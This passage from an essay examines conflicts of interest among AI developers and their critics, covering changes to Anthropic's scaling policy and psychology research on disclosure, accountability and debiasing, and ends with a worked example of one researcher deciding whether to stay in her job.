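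In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares this with a domineering, nationalist post by an American technology entrepreneur. He finds the two plans very different in tone but "basically the exact same thing" in practice. The reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should reach it first.

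Buterin has found the step that the two plans share, but Alexander's plan also requires the leaders to use up their lead by working on safety, and it applies only if a global pause fails. A more precise check is to replace the company's name in the argument with another company's. An Anthropic employee who accepts "we must lead because we are careful" from Anthropic, but not from xAI or a Chinese company, is relying on the claim that Anthropic is more careful. They should be able to support that claim with evidence that the other company could not match.

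Tobacco companies once promoted filtered and low-tar cigarettes to worried smokers, but switching made them little safer. Few people would now take a tobacco company's word that its product was safer than its competitors', and they should ask for outside measurements from an AI company too. But judging the two companies differently is a double standard only if no relevant difference between them explains it. Someone can reject "if we don't sell it, others will" from a tobacco company and accept it from an AI company without being biased, because AI, unlike cigarettes, might cure diseases.

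### Promises to stop

A stopping condition written in advance is hard to weaken later without anyone noticing. Anthropic published the best-known example in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of later changes, and the table lists those most relevant to stopping.

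| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An early threshold for AI that acts on its own leads to more testing, and no longer to stricter safeguards automatically | Abilities at that level do not need those safeguards |
| May 2025 | The next security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk |
| February 2026 | Plans for the company, and recommendations for the whole industry, replace the promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever others do | If careful companies stop alone, careless ones set the pace |
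| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research doesn't count as crossed if overall progress is steady, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration |

Anthropic kept part of the original promise. In May 2025 it introduced the stricter safeguards for its newer models, and Anthropic (2026) says it applied them when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it narrowed the security standard in the same month it first had to meet that standard.

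In February 2026, Anthropic removed the part of its Responsible Scaling Policy that would have required the greatest sacrifice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it was forced to choose whether to keep it. The company acknowledges in the policy that the situation it was preparing for, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

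Competition is a weak explanation for the change, because Amodei had feared an arms race since at least 2017 and Anthropic made the promise anyway. Two of the company's other reasons are stronger. It had expected governments to step in by the time the hardest safeguards were due, and they had not. It also found that tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous enough to require those safeguards. An honest planner could have changed course on learning this, but might also have kept the promise until it came due.

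Anthropic then applied the new policy to its threshold for automated research, which it would consider crossed if its models could replace all its researchers or if AI was doubling the pace of progress. In early November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Five days later Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected "from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company did not think its newest released model had met the threshold by itself.

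Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic does not have to stop when it reaches this point. It must delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, or if every competitor that will have one soon has stronger safety measures than it does. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first condition will seldom hold. Anthropic therefore chose the six-week delay, after dropping the rule that might have required it. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so outsiders have a condition and a date to check.

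Anthropic has already met one dated goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it finished, almost three months early, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. But a promise to do more safety work is much easier to keep than a promise to stop.

### What the belief cost

Giving something up for a belief is good evidence of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. The loss he expected is evidence of his sincerity whether or not he suffered it. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic.

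It is harder to say what a company has given up. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue or part of its lead. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, his examples include holding back the Mythos model for four months. Delaying the next model may also reduce sales, but the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, making its owners richer. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have thought that caution was good for business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

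Making a sacrifice for a belief isn't evidence that the belief is true, since people have given up far more for false ones. A researcher who honestly thinks the work is safe and useful has no reason to give anything up, so the lack of a sacrifice isn't evidence of bad faith.

### Critics' motives

People who warn about AI can also have a stake in their beliefs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, has paid Eliezer Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Nate Soares $235,000. If they announced that the danger was small, they would presumably lose many donors and much of the audience for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

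The usual reply is that people who build AI have far larger financial incentives than their critics. OpenAI has advertised jobs assessing dangerous capabilities at $310,000 to $460,000 before shares, and the founder of a successful AI company can become a billionaire. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and could probably earn more by going back to industry. This is a good reason to discount the critics' word less than an executive's, but not to take it at face value. Critics also have more than money at stake. Like people who build AI, they may have friends and a reputation that depend on their view of it, and their life's work may depend on the danger being real.

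Yudkowsky says that a donor gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He also says that he has sharply changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001, when he decided that building AI as fast as possible might be dangerous, and in the early 2020s, when he gave up hope that technical research would be finished in time. This is evidence that his views don't simply depend on his donors. But both changes made him more worried, so they don't show whether he could become less worried.

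Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs. He says he had argued publicly against the case for AI risk since at least 2023 and had no plan to start an AI company until shortly before he did. Barnett, Yudkowsky and Amodei can therefore all claim to have held their views before they benefited from them. They disagree about whether AI should be built at all, so at least one of them is wrong about something important.

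Some critics have stated what would change their course. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants an immediate pause in AI research to allow time to negotiate with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. His willingness to follow this plan is untested, as is Anthropic's promise to stop. Critics have also had double standards. *What just happened?* argues that much of the AI safety community was once committed to almost never pointing out when AI companies misused its arguments.

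Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks, affects people on every side of the AI debate, whether or not they have a financial stake in it. In a 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues, the odds that people chose to read something that agreed with them were nearly twice the odds that they chose something that did not. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued the same year that experts' intuitions deserve trust only in fields with stable patterns, long practice and quick feedback. Nobody has had such feedback about superintelligence, so twenty years of worrying about it or of building AI trains a person's judgement of it less than twenty years of fighting fires trains a firefighter's judgement of fires.

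### Disclosure and accountability

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the most common remedy, but it can make matters worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins seen briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely suggested a value to each student. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

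| Advisers' incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more suspicious, and they subtracted about $6 from the advice instead of about $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, perhaps because they felt free to exaggerate after giving a warning, or because they expected the discount. The estimators therefore ended up worse off than they would have been without the disclosure. A researcher who begins an essay by declaring their shares may likewise feel entitled to argue harder, and readers may not discount the argument enough.

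Disclosure can work better when people can refuse the conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose their incentives tended to turn down the ones they would have to disclose, and gave better advice as a result. Frontier companies pay staff largely in shares, so employees may not be able to choose another form of pay.

Having to justify a judgement reduces bias only in certain conditions. In an experiment that Philip Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence in a murder case and gave too much weight to whatever they read first. The bias disappeared among those who knew before reading that they would have to explain their verdict. People who found out afterwards were as biased as those who never had to explain themselves.

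Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed such studies in 1999. They concluded that people criticise their own thinking when they know, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to agree with it. If they have already committed themselves, they look for ways to defend the decision. An AI researcher who explains their job to colleagues after accepting it has already committed themselves and also knows what the audience thinks.

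The 1999 review favoured judging people on how they reached a decision rather than on how it turned out. But in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,000 participants, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) found that both kinds of accountability improved accuracy, and that accountability for results improved it more. This finding may not apply to researchers worried about extinction, who will not learn whether they were right as soon as the forecasters did.

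### Arguing the other side, and paying for accuracy

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. People usually find the study they agree with more convincing and come away with more extreme views. Asking participants to be as fair as possible made no difference, but the bias disappeared among others who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

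Linda Babcock and colleagues tried something similar in their mock lawsuit, where warning people about bias had not helped. Some pairs read about the bias and then listed the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,674, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent.

It seems best to keep such lists short. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been inevitable, apparently because ten were so hard to find, while people who had to think of only two did not.

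Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge (2019) studied 290 graduate students who took a single training session on confirmation bias, either before or after an apparently unrelated business case modelled on the disastrous decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those who trained first were less likely to choose the option equivalent to launching. However, their jobs and wealth did not depend on their answers.

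Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) found that paying Americans for correct answers to political questions shrank the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 60 per cent, and by about 80 per cent when they could also earn something for admitting they didn't know. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) found a smaller reduction when people judged whether news headlines were true. Some of these participants may have known the truth but answered differently out of loyalty, in which case the money made their answers more honest without changing what they believed.

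Large payments do little to reduce ordinary errors of reasoning. Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi very high rewards for solving problems that commonly mislead people. The students spent 40 per cent longer on the problems but did hardly any better. In the mock lawsuit, participants still showed a large bias when they were rewarded for guessing the judge's award accurately. Nobody can pay an AI researcher for being right about extinction, but a company could reward accurate forecasts of things that will be known within a year, such as whether a competitor will copy a safety practice.

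### One researcher's decision

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on AI researchers deciding whether to stay in their jobs. The procedure below combines those with the best support in other settings, with Dana, the invented researcher who trains language models, as the example.

1. *Name the reason that matters.* Dana lists her reasons for staying and crosses out each one in turn, asking whether she would still stay. She finds that one of them carries most of the weight, which is that her company makes its competitors more careful.
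2. *Choose a reader before deciding.* She asks a former classmate, now an economist, to go through her reasoning with her in a fortnight. The classmate knows the industry, but Dana has no idea what he thinks she should do.
3. *Change the names.* She rewrites her reason as if an employee of a company she distrusts had written it. It sounds hollow without examples, so she looks for cases in which a competitor copied her company, and finds two good ones and several doubtful ones.
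4. *Argue the other side.* She writes down the two best reasons for leaving. For each piece of evidence she has relied on, she asks whether she would have accepted it if it had pointed the other way. This gets rid of one of her two good cases, because regulators were demanding the same practice at the time.
5. *Make leaving affordable.* She saves a year's living expenses outside the company's shares and finds out what a safety research group would pay her. If she would take that job at her present salary but not at the lower one, she has learned how much of her reason is money.
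6. *Set a condition and a date.* She decides to stay for now, and writes that if no competitor has adopted one of her company's safety practices by 1 June, she will apply to the safety group. Her classmate keeps a copy.

On 1 June no competitor has done so. Dana is tempted to say that competitors need more time, which may be true. She can still decide that she chose a bad condition, but she has to explain that decision to someone who has the original condition in front of him, and she has to write the next one before she knows whether it will be met.
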